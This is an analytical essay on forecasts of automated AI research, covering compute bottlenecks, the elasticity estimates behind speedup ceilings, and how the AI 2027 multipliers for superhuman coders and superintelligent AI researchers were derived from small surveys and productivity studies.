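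where σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. At zero, research needs all tasks in fixed proportions. As σ approaches 1, a company can more easily make do with less of one task and more of another. In the model, people who lose their old tasks to AI move to the remaining ones.

In Newman's example, people must still do 1% of the work. If the elasticity of substitution is zero, the whole staff moves to that 1% and finishes it 100 times faster, so Newman's limit on the speedup is 100. With an elasticity of 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses, the limit is about 134,000. If people must do 10% of the tasks, the limit is 10 with an elasticity of zero and about 370 with 0.61. Newman's limit is therefore the strictest case, in which the company can't make up for the work AI does badly by doing more of the work it does well.

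The larger numbers are not very reliable. Tadepalli takes the 0.61 from *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's economic model of automation, and such values draw on data about labour and capital across the economy. *GATE* acknowledges that using a single constant number is a simplification, because the ways people and AI complement each other are probably more varied and will change over time. Tadepalli tests values from 0 to 0.83, which give ceilings from 100 to more than 500 billion for Newman's 1%.

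In the model, automating more tasks also isn't enough by itself. If the number of chips for running AIs is fixed, a company that automates more tasks has to spread the same AI labour across more of them, so it also needs each chip to do more work. Tadepalli distinguishes capability, the share of tasks AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work AI does per unit of computing power, and finds that the slower of the two eventually limits the pace of research. In 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from published estimates, efficiency was the slower one 80% of the time.

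This seemingly reassuring result depends on how Tadepalli measures capability. The model ranks tasks by how long they take a skilled person, and assumes that an AI can do every task up to some length and none beyond it. It therefore can't represent a short task that AI does badly, such as glancing at a chart and noticing that something is wrong. If those are the tasks that hold research back, the estimate overstates AI's capability.

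### Experiment compute

Even when AIs can do all the work of research without waiting for people, experiments will still have to wait for chips. AI companies already use most of their research computing power on experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute in 2024 on experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a public model, and 10% on final training runs.

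The worry is that computing power would limit the speed of research. Better planning saves some of it, but past a certain point another million AI researchers would just be waiting for experiments to finish. Ideas also get harder to find, so each new improvement needs more experiments than the last.

Forethought's article quotes the research group Epoch AI, which used an estimate of how easily labour and machinery replace each other in American manufacturing. This estimate corresponds to an exponent of −0.4. If the same exponent applied to AI research, the research could never go more than about six times faster on the same chips. According to Davidson, economists' estimates for various parts of the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the maximum speed-up between about 2 and 100 times.

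Davidson doubts that these estimates apply to automated AI research. They typically come from situations in which the ratio of labour to capital changed about twofold, whereas automated research would change it by a factor of hundreds or thousands. They measure the effect of hiring more workers, but AI workers would also become smarter and faster. AI researchers can learn a lot from experiments on tiny models, while a manufacturer would learn little from testing a design on a tiny washing machine. More efficient algorithms also let a company run more experiments of a given quality on the same chips.

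He also points out that there may be several ways to improve AI, such as better experiment design or better software around existing models, and a company needs only one that doesn't require much computing power. In the long run, firms tend to reorganize around whatever input has become plentiful, and AIs might do this in days or weeks.

Davidson concludes that the exponent is probably between −0.2 and 0, based partly on which ceilings he finds plausible. After thinking through what abundant labour could do and talking to AI researchers, he finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible. This is a reasonable way to choose an exponent, but the exponent can't then be used as separate evidence for a high ceiling.

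The best objection to Davidson's optimism is that the scarce input may be the number of experiments close in size to the company's largest models. More efficient algorithms don't increase that number, because the largest models grow along with them. Davidson answers that experiments on small models may be enough, and that the number of large experiments has fallen over the past ten years without algorithmic progress slowing down.

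It is still unclear whether small experiments are enough. Henry Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a guest article for Epoch AI, says a key crux is whether important improvements found on small models also work on large ones. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* adds that a handful of changes whose benefits grow with scale may account for much of the measured progress in algorithms. An AI researcher with brilliant taste might overlook such a change if it could only test it on small models.

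In the LessWrong discussion of *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, a commenter gave another argument against low limits on how much better researchers could speed up progress. The commenter imagined a company with OpenAI's chips but staffed by aliens who think ten times more slowly than people, and the best of whom is only as good as OpenAI's median technical employee. The commenter guessed that this company would make progress perhaps ten times more slowly than OpenAI. If so, staff who were ten times faster than OpenAI's, and all as good as its best, should speed up progress by a similar factor. It would be an odd coincidence if extra ability stopped being useful at exactly the level of OpenAI's current staff.

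Davidson thought this was probably the strongest argument against the version with near-frontier experiments, though not a decisive one. Human researchers ask for more chips, which suggests that chips already limit them to some extent, whereas the aliens might have more than they could use. But Davidson agreed that even the aliens could probably use extra chips, for example by letting a program search blindly through many model designs.

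### Measuring how far labour can replace chips

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate from data how easily computing power can replace researchers. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and looked at how the companies responded. If companies respond by buying so much more computing power that it takes up a larger share of their research budgets, this suggests that it can replace researchers fairly easily.

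The companies did respond in this way, and Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58. Any value above 1 means there is no ceiling. But when they repeated the analysis with near-frontier experiments in place of raw computing power, the estimate dropped to −0.10. Such experiments had become more expensive because frontier models grew faster than chip prices fell, so the same spending now looked like companies paying more for something they couldn't do without. An elasticity can't be negative, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without more experiments.

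So the same data support both extremes, depending on what counts as the input. For the second estimate, Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing power, so they set it at one third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a single report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that the estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate for OpenAI in the same year in which experiments used nine times as much compute as final training runs. The two figures probably rest on different definitions of research, but a gap this wide shows how little outsiders know about the most important number in the calculation.

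Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. Anson Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the whole debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realize, and that experiments are the best way to improve it.

In AI Futures Project's model of December 2025, better coding matters less and less once compute for experiments becomes scarce, and the fastest takeoffs usually come from improving research taste. The model doesn't include the possibility that companies with abundant AI labour will switch to research that needs fewer chips. Lifland expected them to switch, which was one of his reasons for expecting a slightly faster takeoff than the model predicts.

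### Where the multipliers of 5 and 25 came from

The 2025 forecast dealt with the shortage of chips more roughly. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that superhuman coders would make coding about 100 times faster, and then asked how much that would speed up research as a whole. By Amdahl's law alone, getting to 5 this way would require coding to take up about 81% of the time. They mostly looked instead for ways in which plentiful coding could get more out of the same chips:

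| Effect of superhuman coders | Estimated factor |
|---|---|
| Putting all chips on the most urgent project | 1.5 to 3 |
| Running smaller experiments where possible | 1.2 to 2 |
| Wasting fewer chips on bugs and hopeless runs | 1.2 to 2 |
| Running more sophisticated experiments | 1.1 to 1.5 |
| Blind spots, because all the coders are copies | 0.8 to 1 |

Suppose a team normally gets a fifth of its company's chips. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that if the team got all of them today, it would go only about one and a half times faster. Most of the chips would sit idle while people wrote the next experiment. With almost instant coding, the next experiment would be ready as soon as the last one ended, and the team could go about five times faster.

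Multiplying the factors gave 5.8, with a 90% interval from 3.4 to 10. This was rounded down to 5 because the same method gave an implausibly high answer for an SAR, although superhuman coders would also help somewhat with choosing experiments, which was a reason for a higher estimate.

For the SAR, Kokotajlo and Lifland multiplied the effect of superhuman coders by seven more factors, including 2 to 8 for the better taste that comes from having more AIs think about each decision, and 1.5 to 5 for the better taste of each AI. They thought the result, 417, was too high and relied on two other methods.

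If researchers work 30 times faster on the same chips, they have only a thirtieth as much computing power for each hour they experience. To estimate how much this would slow research, Kokotajlo and Lifland used two informal polls. In a Twitter poll with 185 answers, the median respondent expected ten times more computing power to make their research 1.2 to 2 times faster. On Slack, six AI safety researchers answered a similar question and also estimated how fast they would work with a tenth of their computing power. Their median estimate for the latter was 60% of normal speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% because frontier research needs more chips than safety research.

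They then extended the estimate from a tenth of the computing power to a thirtieth:

0.4^(log 30 ÷ log 10) = 0.22

30 × 0.22 ≈ 7

The first line contains a small error. The exponent is about 1.48, and 0.4 to that power is 0.26, so the second line should give about 7.8. Correcting this raises the final multiplier only from 26 to about 29. Lowering the poll's answer from 60% to 40% has a much larger effect. With the original 60%, the same calculation would have given 14 instead of 7, and a final multiplier of about 52. Lifland also wanted to raise the 7 to about 10 because AIs don't need to sleep, but Kokotajlo preferred to leave it.

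To get from 7 to the full SAR, they multiplied by 3 for having 30 times as many workers and by 2.5 for making every worker as good as the best. They then reduced the result by between 5% and 75% because the AIs would mostly be copies of each other. This gave 26, with a 90% interval from 8 to 139.

The other method used interviews from March 2024, in which five current or former employees of leading AI companies imagined having 30 copies of every colleague, each working 30 times faster. Their estimates of the speedup in AI progress ranged from about 1.5 to 20 times and averaged about 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled the average, because only about half of AI progress came from software, then multiplied by 2.5 to account for the higher quality of the workers. The result was 24, and they settled on 25.

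The same five people also estimated the separate effects, such as catching bugs in advance or running smaller experiments. The product of those estimates was 14, almost three times their direct estimate. People seem to overestimate when they guess many factors and multiply them, perhaps because they count the same savings in computing power under several factors. Kokotajlo and Lifland rejected the 417 as too high, but they used the same method to get their multiplier of 5 for superhuman coders, which may also be too high.

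The two multipliers, 26 and 24, were closer than expected. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both calculations include the same factor of 2.5 for replacing ordinary researchers with the best ones. That factor comes from a survey of eight people. Without it, both methods would give a multiplier of about 10.

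## How the gap between median and best researchers is measured

Those eight people have even more influence over the higher milestones. A superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) must double the gap between a company's median researcher and its best one, so a forecaster needs to know how wide that gap is and on what scale to double it.

### Twice the gap, on which scale?

In the 2025 definition, Kokotajlo and Lifland measure the gap by the value of researchers' labour, meaning how good they are at the thinking their job requires, and leave out time spent waiting for chips. An SIAR must also have the same 30-fold speed and number as a 2025 SAR, so the two milestones differ only in skill.

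Suppose the best researcher is worth ten times the median one, and an SIAR is two more such gaps above the best. On a logarithmic scale, which measures gaps as ratios, the SIAR is worth a hundred times the best researcher. On an ordinary scale, the gap between 1 and 10 is 9, so two more gaps bring the SIAR to 28, less than three times the best researcher's value.

Kokotajlo and Lifland chose the logarithmic scale because they think it fits researchers' abilities better. They assume that the value of labour within a company follows a lognormal distribution, meaning that the logarithms of the values form a bell curve. In such a distribution, most people are fairly close together and a few are far ahead. The lower half of a real company doesn't fit this so well. Judging by salaries, the worst researcher seems to be much closer to the median than the best one is, probably because companies turn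 away anyone below a certain level. Kokotajlo and Lifland left this out for lack of time, but it doesn't affect the definition of an SIAR, which depends only on the median and the best.

The forecast mistakenly treats two different measures of an SIAR's lead over the best researcher as the same. It describes this lead as "2 doublings more" than the best researcher's lead over the median, then restates it as "2x greater in log space". Suppose the best researcher is worth eight times the median one, which is a gap of three doublings. Adding two doublings makes five, so an SIAR would be 32 times as good as the best researcher. Doubling the gap instead makes six, so it would be 64 times as good. The forecast's calculation squares the eightfold ratio to get 64, so it uses twice the gap in log space.

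### What the eight people answered

Between November 2024 and March 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland questioned friends who were current or former researchers or engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They asked how much faster research would go if everyone at the company were as good as its best person rather than its median person. Before seeing the answers, they had guessed 4 times faster. The median of the eight answers was 6.25 times, though one passage of the forecast gives about 6.5. For research taste alone, excluding engineering skill, the median answer was 3.25 times.

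If the effects of the two skills multiply, engineering accounts for a factor of about 1.9 (6.25 ÷ 3.25). The respondents apparently thought researchers at the same company differ more in choosing and interpreting experiments than in carrying them out.

The forecast uses the two answers for different milestones. The multiplier of 25 for an SAR includes a factor of 2.5, the square root of 6.25. Kokotajlo and Lifland took the square root because a real company already has some excellent people, so they assumed it was halfway, on a logarithmic scale, between a company of median researchers and a company of the best ones. For an SIAR they used 3.25, because taste is more likely to limit progress once AIs do all the engineering superbly.

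Eight friends of the forecasters are a poor sample. None of them has worked at a company where everyone was as good as the best person, so they had to imagine one, and they may not all have imagined the same thing. A company's best researcher may be valuable partly because she sets a direction for a hundred colleagues, and a hundred copies of her couldn't all do that. Kokotajlo and Lifland also point to the very large salaries that AI companies pay their top researchers. These salaries support a wide gap, but they depend on rival offers as well as ability, so they don't show whether the gap is 3 or 10.

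The survey also differs from the definition in that respondents estimated the speed of research, which depends on chips as well as labour, while the definition concerns only the value of labour. This mismatch need not change the estimate of an SIAR's speed advantage. Suppose research speed grows with the square root of the value of labour. A speed gap of 3.25 then means a labour gap of about 10.6. An SIAR's labour is worth 10.6 × 10.6, or about 112, times the best person's, so its speed advantage is the square root of 112, or about 10.6. Squaring 3.25 directly gives the same answer.

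This method works if research speed scales as any power of labour, but it fails if scarce chips cap research speed. A company near that cap would gain much less from an SIAR than the survey implies.

### From 3.25 to 250

The step from the survey to the SIAR's progress multiplier is short:

3.25 × 3.25 ≈ 10

25 × 10 = 250

The calculation squares the gap, so it also squares any error in it. If respondents overestimated the gap by 50%, the final multiplier would be more than twice as high as it should be. The table shows the results of the same arithmetic for several possible gaps, without rounding 10.6 down to 10, and what the "two doublings more" wording would have required.

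| Gap between median and best | SIAR compared with the best: twice the gap in log space | SIAR compared with the best: two doublings more | Progress multiplier, using twice the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 times | 8 times | 100 |
| 3.25 (survey, taste only) | 10.6 times | 13 times | 264 |
| 4 (guess before the survey) | 16 times | 16 times | 400 |
| 6.25 (survey, all skills) | 39 times | 25 times | 977 |
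| 10 | 100 times | 40 times | 2,500 |

The two readings agree only at a gap of 4, which is what Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed before the survey. They are still close at 3.25, so the slip has little effect on the published forecast. Choosing the taste answer matters far more. If Kokotajlo and Lifland had used the answer for all skills instead, the multiplier would have been almost 1,000.

The table's last row corresponds to a guess by Ryan Greenblatt. In the comments on *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, he wrote that the median employee of an AI company is probably ten times worse than the best at using computing power. On a naive extrapolation, an AI that beat the best employee by twice this gap would be 100 times better than that employee at using computing power. Greenblatt was asking to what extent better researchers could make up for scarce chips, and he didn't turn this number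 into a progress multiplier.

Greenblatt and the forecasters could therefore agree on the definition of an SIAR and still be describing systems of very different ability. Greenblatt's would get 100 times as much out of the company's chips as the best human researcher does, while the forecasters' would get about ten times as much.

### Counting in standard deviations

Since the redefinition of December 2025, AI Futures Project has measured the gap in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread for a bell curve, rather than by putting a price on labour. Someone one standard deviation above the median is better than 84% of people, someone two above is better than about 98%, and someone 3.1 above is better than 99.9%.

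To place an AI on this scale, take whatever process produced the company's researchers and imagine repeating it without end, for example on parallel Earths. Find the share of all these researchers that the AI outperforms. Then look up how many standard deviations above the median a person with that rank would be on a bell curve. An AI is an SIAR when

SIAR − best = 2 × (best − median)

The median researcher is at zero on this scale, so an SIAR scores three times as high as the best researcher. It must also qualify as an automated coder and stay within the same compute budgets as an SAR.

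Suppose the company has 1,000 researchers whose skill follows a bell curve. On average, the best of them will be about 3.2 standard deviations above the median. An SIAR would then be about 9.7 standard deviations above it. Fewer than one person in a billion trillion would be that good, so the definition has to imagine an unlimited number of Earths. A scale based on differences between humans may also not be meaningful that far above the median.

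The measured gap depends on the number of researchers. The best of 100 people is typically 2.5 standard deviations above the median, which puts an SIAR at 7.5. The best of 10,000 is at about 3.9, which puts an SIAR at 11.6. A company that hired more people of the same quality would therefore raise the bar even if its AI stayed the same. AI Futures Project compares an SAR with the staff of a present-day company, and if an SIAR is compared with the same staff, later hiring makes no difference. The bar still depends on who counts as a researcher. It would be noticeably lower if it were based on the hundred people who choose the company's experiments than if it were based on the thousand who work on them.

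### What a standard deviation is worth

An AI's rank among researchers doesn't determine how much it will speed up a company's research. If the best researchers are all nearly equally good, an AI might outrank every researcher on a million Earths and still be only slightly more useful than the best of them. The AI Futures Model therefore needs a rule for converting standard deviations into research taste.

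The rule gives the median researcher a taste of 1. The top researcher, whom the model puts at the 99.9th percentile, or 3.1 standard deviations, has a taste of M. Every standard deviation multiplies taste by the same factor, so for anyone s deviations above the median,

taste = M^(s ÷ 3.1)

If M is 4, each standard deviation multiplies a researcher's taste by about 1.56. An SIAR is 9.3 standard deviations above the median, three times as far as the top researcher, so its taste is 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 times as good as the median researcher's and 16 times as good as the top researcher's.

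This is the same squaring as in the 2025 definition. When each standard deviation multiplies value by a fixed amount, doubling a gap in standard deviations is equivalent to doubling it in log space. The two definitions would differ only if the value of researchers' work weren't lognormally distributed. Suppose a company had 999 researchers of nearly equal value and one who was worth ten of them. The 2025 definition would require an AI worth 100 times as much as that person. Under the newer definition, the company could say how rare an SIAR's skill would be, but not how much it would be worth.

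The value of M is still largely a matter of judgement. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, each gave a central estimate:

| Forecaster | Top researcher's taste compared with the median's | SIAR compared with the top researcher | SIAR compared with the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, before the update | 3.7 | 14 | 51 |
| Lifland | 4 | 16 | 64 |
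| Kokotajlo | 4 | 16 | 64 |
| Halstead | 4.35 | 19 | 82 |

Lifland raised his estimate because of a then-unpublished test of research taste by P-Zero Research, which also influenced Halstead. Kokotajlo did not change his. All three estimates are higher than the 3.25 from the survey of eight, so an SIAR now has to be 16 to 19 times as good as the top researcher at choosing and interpreting experiments, compared with about ten times in 2025. The model also limits how good taste can get, so its own figures for an SIAR are somewhat lower than this simple rule gives.

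The forecasters work together and share much of their evidence, so the closeness of their three estimates is less reassuring than it would be if they worked independently. Greenblatt's estimate of a tenfold gap is well outside their range, but it concerns the use of computing power in general and may include some engineering skill.

Survey answers from 12 people provide a little evidence that, among human researchers, every standard deviation multiplies taste by the same factor. If this rule holds, the factor should be the same between the 90th percentile and the top as between the median and the top. The model's developers compared the two, with a ratio of 1 meaning a perfect fit. They got 1.01 when they assumed a company of 1,000 researchers and 0.95 for a company of 100. Twelve people's impressions can't establish much, but this check would probably have exposed a badly wrong rule.

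The rule can also show how much company size matters, if we assume that the best of 1,000 researchers has four times the median's taste and that a standard deviation is worth the same at companies of other sizes.

| Researchers | Best researcher, in standard deviations | SIAR, in standard deviations | Best researcher's taste compared with the median's | SIAR's taste compared with the best researcher's |
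|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 2.9 | 8.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 9.7 | 4 | 16 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 11.6 | 5.2 | 27 |

Defining an SIAR using a company of 10,000 researchers instead of 100 makes it about three times as good relative to the best person. The choice of company matters more than the disagreement among the three forecasters.

### Standard deviations or ranks

In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Greenblatt considered a different scale, based on rank within a profession. Moving from 1,000th best to 100th is as big a step on this scale as moving from tenth to first. A person one step above first would be the best in that profession across ten Earths.

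His example is a field of 2 million people. He puts the median employee of a leading AI company at 1.5 standard deviations above the field's median and the company's few best researchers at 4.5, so one gap is 3 standard deviations. The median employee ranks about 134,000th in the field and the best researchers rank about seventh, a factor of roughly 20,000.

Going up two more gaps from the best researcher gives very different results on the two scales. If the gap is measured by rank, the result is the best researcher across about 57 million Earths. If it is measured in standard deviations, the result is someone 10.5 standard deviations above the median, and finding a person that good would take more than ten billion billion Earths.

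The results differ because each additional standard deviation improves a person's rank by a larger factor. In Greenblatt's field, going from one standard deviation to two takes a person from about 300,000th place to 50,000th, a sixfold improvement. Going from three to four takes them from 2,700th to 63rd, a 43-fold improvement. Greenblatt prefers standard deviations overall, but he thinks ranks may describe AI progress better around the level of the best humans.

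"Twice the gap" has no meaning until someone chooses a scale. The scale AI Futures Project chose requires an SIAR to be much more capable than a definition based on ranks would.

### From one company to a whole profession

In the 2025 definition, Kokotajlo and Lifland require an SIAR to have a lead over the researchers at one leading company. They require artificial superintelligence (ASI) to have the same kind of lead over everyone in a profession, and to have it in every cognitive task.

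The median researcher at a leading AI company was chosen over a great many other applicants, so the median person in the whole field is weaker. Measuring from the field's median therefore widens the gap between median and best, and an AI needs a bigger lead over the best person to be ahead by twice that gap. In Greenblatt's field of 2 million, the best person is about 5 standard deviations above the median. An AI that leads the best person by twice that gap is 15 standard deviations above the median, while an SIAR is at 10.5. The 4.5 difference is three quarters of the 6 standard deviations between the company's best researchers and an SIAR.

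In the comments on *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, one of the forecasters also estimated that switching from one company to the whole field would take about 0.75 times as many doublings of research effort as getting from SAR to SIAR. Extending the lead from AI research to every other task would take another 0.5, for a total of 1.25. The agreement on 0.75 is partly luck, since Greenblatt's inputs are round guesses.

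Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that the median machine-learning professional is slightly better than the worst researcher at the company. If the worst researcher is as far below the company's median as the best is above it, the gap between the field's median and the best researcher is a little under twice the gap between the company's median and the best. An AI that exceeds the best researcher by twice the field's gap would then be a little under four company gaps above that researcher. An SIAR is two company gaps above, so a little under two remain, which is slightly less than the step from SAR to SIAR.

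The salary evidence counts against this argument. If hiring standards keep the worst researcher only half a company gap below the median, the field's gap is at most one and a half company gaps, and the remaining distance falls to about half the step from SAR to SIAR.

Another of Kokotajlo and Lifland's guesses suggests the opposite. They think the median researcher at a frontier company probably has at least 3 times the taste of the median AI researcher worldwide, and possibly 10 times. Multiplying by the survey's 3.25 makes the field's gap about 10 to 33. Squaring this and comparing it with an SIAR implies that an ASI would have to be 9 to 100 times better at AI research than an SIAR, whereas three quarters of a tenfold step is only about 5.6 times. How capable an ASI must be therefore depends heavily on how selective the leading companies are, which nobody seems to have measured.

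The ASI's progress multiplier depends on the same total of 1.25 steps. One step, from SAR to SIAR, multiplies progress by 10, so 1.25 steps multiply it by about 18. That would raise the SIAR's multiplier of 250 to roughly 4,400. Kokotajlo and Lifland reduced the 18 to 8 because they expected smaller returns from research by then, and arrived at 2,000. They describe the 8 as a gain over an SAR, but 8 times the SAR's multiplier of 25 is only 200, so they must have meant an SIAR.

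This multiplier rises with skill in other fields, which is a little odd because skill at contract law doesn't make experiments run faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland expected many research skills to carry over to other work, so an AI would need only somewhat more general ability to excel in every field. If a company broadened its AI by raising that general ability, the AI would get better at research too. If the company instead trained it separately for each profession, the extra half step would add little to the speed of research.

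### A common population for every job

Comparing an ASI with whole professions creates a new difficulty because professions differ in size. If an ASI must be three times as far above the median as the best person is, it would need to be about 9.7 standard deviations above the median in a speciality with 1,000 members and about 15 in one with 2 million. The larger speciality would have the higher bar even if its work were no harder. The bar may also be lower in a profession that admits only very able people, because its median member may be close to its best, and doubling that small gap would be fairly easy.

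In December 2025, AI Futures Project began using the same population to define the median for every job. The "median professional" is now the hypothetical person who would rank in the middle if everyone who took the SAT, the American college entrance exam, had trained professionally for the work. A small or very selective profession no longer gets an easier standard. The drawback is that nobody can observe this median, since most people who took the exam never trained as surgeons or machine-learning researchers.

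The newer definition also includes a more concrete test. If an ASI were dropped into the present day with a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, it could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, and its lead over the best human at those jobs would be twice that person's lead over the imaginary median. AI Futures Project has a separate milestone, top-human-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), for an AI that only has to match the best experts. It uses the same 95% of remote jobs but requires no lead over the best person, so it doesn't depend on the size of any gap between people.

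The 95% threshold also loosens the requirement for an ASI. In 2025, an AI would not have qualified if people remained competitive at even one cognitive task. Now it can fall short in up to 5% of remote jobs, and jobs that need physical presence don't count.

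## Whether gaps of this size are plausible beyond the human range

The SIAR milestone assumes that the best researchers at a company are several times as valuable as the median ones, and that an AI could be ahead of the best by twice that gap. We can test the first claim against the records of real researchers. No such records exist for skill above the best human, so the second depends on extrapolation and on comparisons with fields where AI has already overtaken people.

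### How unequal researchers are

In *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories*, Shockley (1957) counted the papers that staff at large laboratories published and found that some people produced new science at least fifty times as fast as others. People differ far less in how fast they run a mile or talk. The logarithms of the publication rates roughly formed a bell curve, so the rates were roughly lognormal, the distribution Kokotajlo and Lifland later assumed for AI researchers. The fiftyfold gap is between the fastest and slowest researchers, so the gap between the best researcher and the median one must be smaller.

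Shockley's explanation was that several things must go right before a paper appears, and that a researcher's abilities at each of them multiply. Montroll and Shlesinger (1982), in *On 1/f noise and other distributions with long tails*, showed mathematically that work with many independent subtasks leads to a lognormal distribution. If one researcher is 50% better than a colleague at each of eight steps, she produces about 26 times as much (1.5 to the eighth power), without being extraordinary at any of them. An AI with the same lead at seven steps but a tenth of the colleague's ability at the eighth would produce only 1.7 times as much as the colleague.

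Kokotajlo and Lifland base their belief in a wide gap on their survey, conversations with researchers at AI companies, and differences in pay. Differences in pay are hard to convert into differences in skill. In Shockley's laboratories, a researcher had to produce 30% to 50% more to earn 10% more. If that held for larger differences, someone with twice the median salary would have produced 7 to 19 times as much, so pay would greatly understate the gap. But by the same rule, a researcher with ten times the median salary would be more than 500 times as productive, which is hard to believe of anyone at an AI company.

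Pay can also overstate the gap. Suppose a researcher directs $100 million of computing power a year and gets 10% more out of it than a colleague would. She is worth $10 million a year more to the company, although her judgement is only 10% better. High salaries show that companies care a great deal about differences in skill, but those differences may be small.

### Skill and luck

Some researchers look better than their colleagues because they were lucky. 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021), an informal review of the academic literature, mentions the popular figure that the top 10% of scientists get five times as many citations over their careers as the other 90%. It describes such differences as important but often oversold, and examines how much of them was predictable. Only the predictable part matters for an SIAR, because an AI that matched a famous scientist's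 abilities would not also have her luck.

In 2016, Sinatra, Wang and colleagues tried to separate the two in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*. They followed 2,887 physicists who had published in the *Physical Review* journals for at least 20 years, and counted the citations each paper received in its first ten years. A physicist's most-cited paper was equally likely to be her first, her last or any in between. That timing is consistent with pure luck, but simulated careers in which everyone's papers drew their citations from the same pool didn't match the data. The physicists who wrote the most-cited papers also tended to get more citations for the rest of their work.

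Sinatra and colleagues therefore split the citations of each paper into two factors:

citations = Q × p

The factor p is the luck of the individual paper. Q belongs to the person and stays roughly constant over a career. Both follow lognormal distributions, so their measured spread also tells us how much an exceptional person or an exceptionally lucky paper gains:

| Factor | Variance of its logarithm | Effect of one standard deviation | One in a thousand, compared with the median |
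|---|---|---|---|
| Q (the person) | 0.21 | 1.6 times | 4 times |
| p (luck) | 0.93 | 2.6 times | 20 times |

Luck accounts for about four fifths of the variation between papers, so ranking physicists by their best paper would mostly pick out the lucky ones. But physicists still differ individually, and the best in a thousand has about four times the median's Q. AI Futures Project's forecasters put the best AI researcher's taste at 4 to 4.35 times the median's. The close match is partly a coincidence, because citations don't measure the speed of research and physicists with long careers are a different group from an AI company's staff. Still, the forecasters' estimate would look much worse if the physicists' ratio had been 1.2 or 40.

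The study also suggests that writing more papers does little to make up for a low Q. A physicist with a Q of 1.2 has to write at least 100 papers to expect one with 30 citations. A physicist with a Q of 10 who writes the same number can expect 250 citations for their most-cited paper. Doubling the number of papers adds only seven citations to the first physicist's most-cited paper, but more than 50 to the second's.

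### What else could produce the gap

Q is whatever stays constant about a person, and talent is only one possibility. Sinatra and colleagues acknowledge that it could reflect education, institution, gender or the fortunes of a subfield, and that their equations would be the same if it did. Their sample also leaves out everyone who quit academia early. *Success and luck in creative careers* (2019) finds that the same split between luck and a personal factor fits careers in film, music and books, but that fit doesn't show what the personal factor is.

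*Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) proposes an explanation that doesn't depend on talent. Scientists copy about 80% of their citations from the reference lists of other papers, so papers that already have citations collect more. An extended version of this copying model can also produce scientists with many highly cited papers. This is less of a problem in AI research, because a change that makes a model learn faster does so no matter who thought of it.

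It isn't protected from favouritism in handing out chips. A researcher whose first experiment happens to succeed may get more computing power, run more experiments and have more successes. Research funding works in a similar way. *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) cites a finding that applicants who narrowly won a grant later received more than twice as much further funding as those who narrowly lost.

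Ibrahim and Zaki looked for this kind of momentum among people who publish software packages on GitHub. They measured a project's impact by how many other packages came to depend on it within five years. If success comes from a lasting trait, a person's first and tenth projects should be about as similar in impact as her first and second. If one success temporarily boosts the next, the similarity should fade as projects get further apart. In the main analysis of 14,091 careers, the lasting trait explained about a fifth of the similarity between neighbouring projects, and momentum explained the rest. But the data had a gap of more than two years, and other ways of handling the gap raised the trait's share to 35% or even 100%.

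A researcher's personal factor may change over time. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) models careers in which it rises temporarily. The "best researcher" in a survey may therefore be someone on a hot streak, and an AI would have to match her at her peak.

Credit for team work is harder to judge at an AI company, where hundreds of people may contribute to one model. The physics results held when Sinatra and colleagues divided credit unevenly among co-authors, and leaving out individual collaborators barely changed a person's Q. How credit was divided mattered more in Ibrahim and Zaki's software data. The lasting trait explained a median of 23.5% of the variation in impact when contributors shared credit in proportion to their work, but 11.7% when the main contributors shared it equally.

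Q includes better projects whether a researcher picks them herself or her manager reserves the most promising ones for her. Only the projects she picks herself belong in the gap, because they are a result of her taste.

Finally, hiring narrows the range of skill in the lower half of a company's staff. Suppose a company hires the best 1,000 of 100,000 researchers, whose skills are normally distributed. Its worst researcher is 2.3 standard deviations above the field's median, its median researcher is 2.6 above, and its best is 4.3 above. The best researcher's lead over the company's median is almost seven times the median's lead over the worst, so we can infer very little about the upper half of the staff from the lower half.

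This example can also be used to check Kokotajlo and Lifland's guesses. If the company's best researcher has 3.25 times the median employee's taste, as in their survey, then the median employee must have about six times the taste of the median researcher in the field. That is within the range they guessed, 3 to 10 times, so their numbers are at least consistent with one another.

The evidence supports a lasting gap of roughly three- or fourfold between the median and best researchers, though some of it probably comes from position rather than skill. Greenblatt's tenfold gap would need another source, such as engineering ability.

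### The case for a high ceiling

The multiplier of 250 requires an SIAR to get about ten times as much from its experiments as the best human. Kokotajlo and Lifland think AI could eventually be at least 1,000 times as skilled as the best human at choosing experiments.

Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that the median researcher at a leading company is several times better than the median researcher worldwide, and that the best is about three times better again. Since the gaps don't seem to shrink toward the top, they see no sign that the best people are near a limit. Greenblatt used the same reasoning in the comments on *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* to defend the idea that an AI could be 100 times better than the best employee at using computing power.

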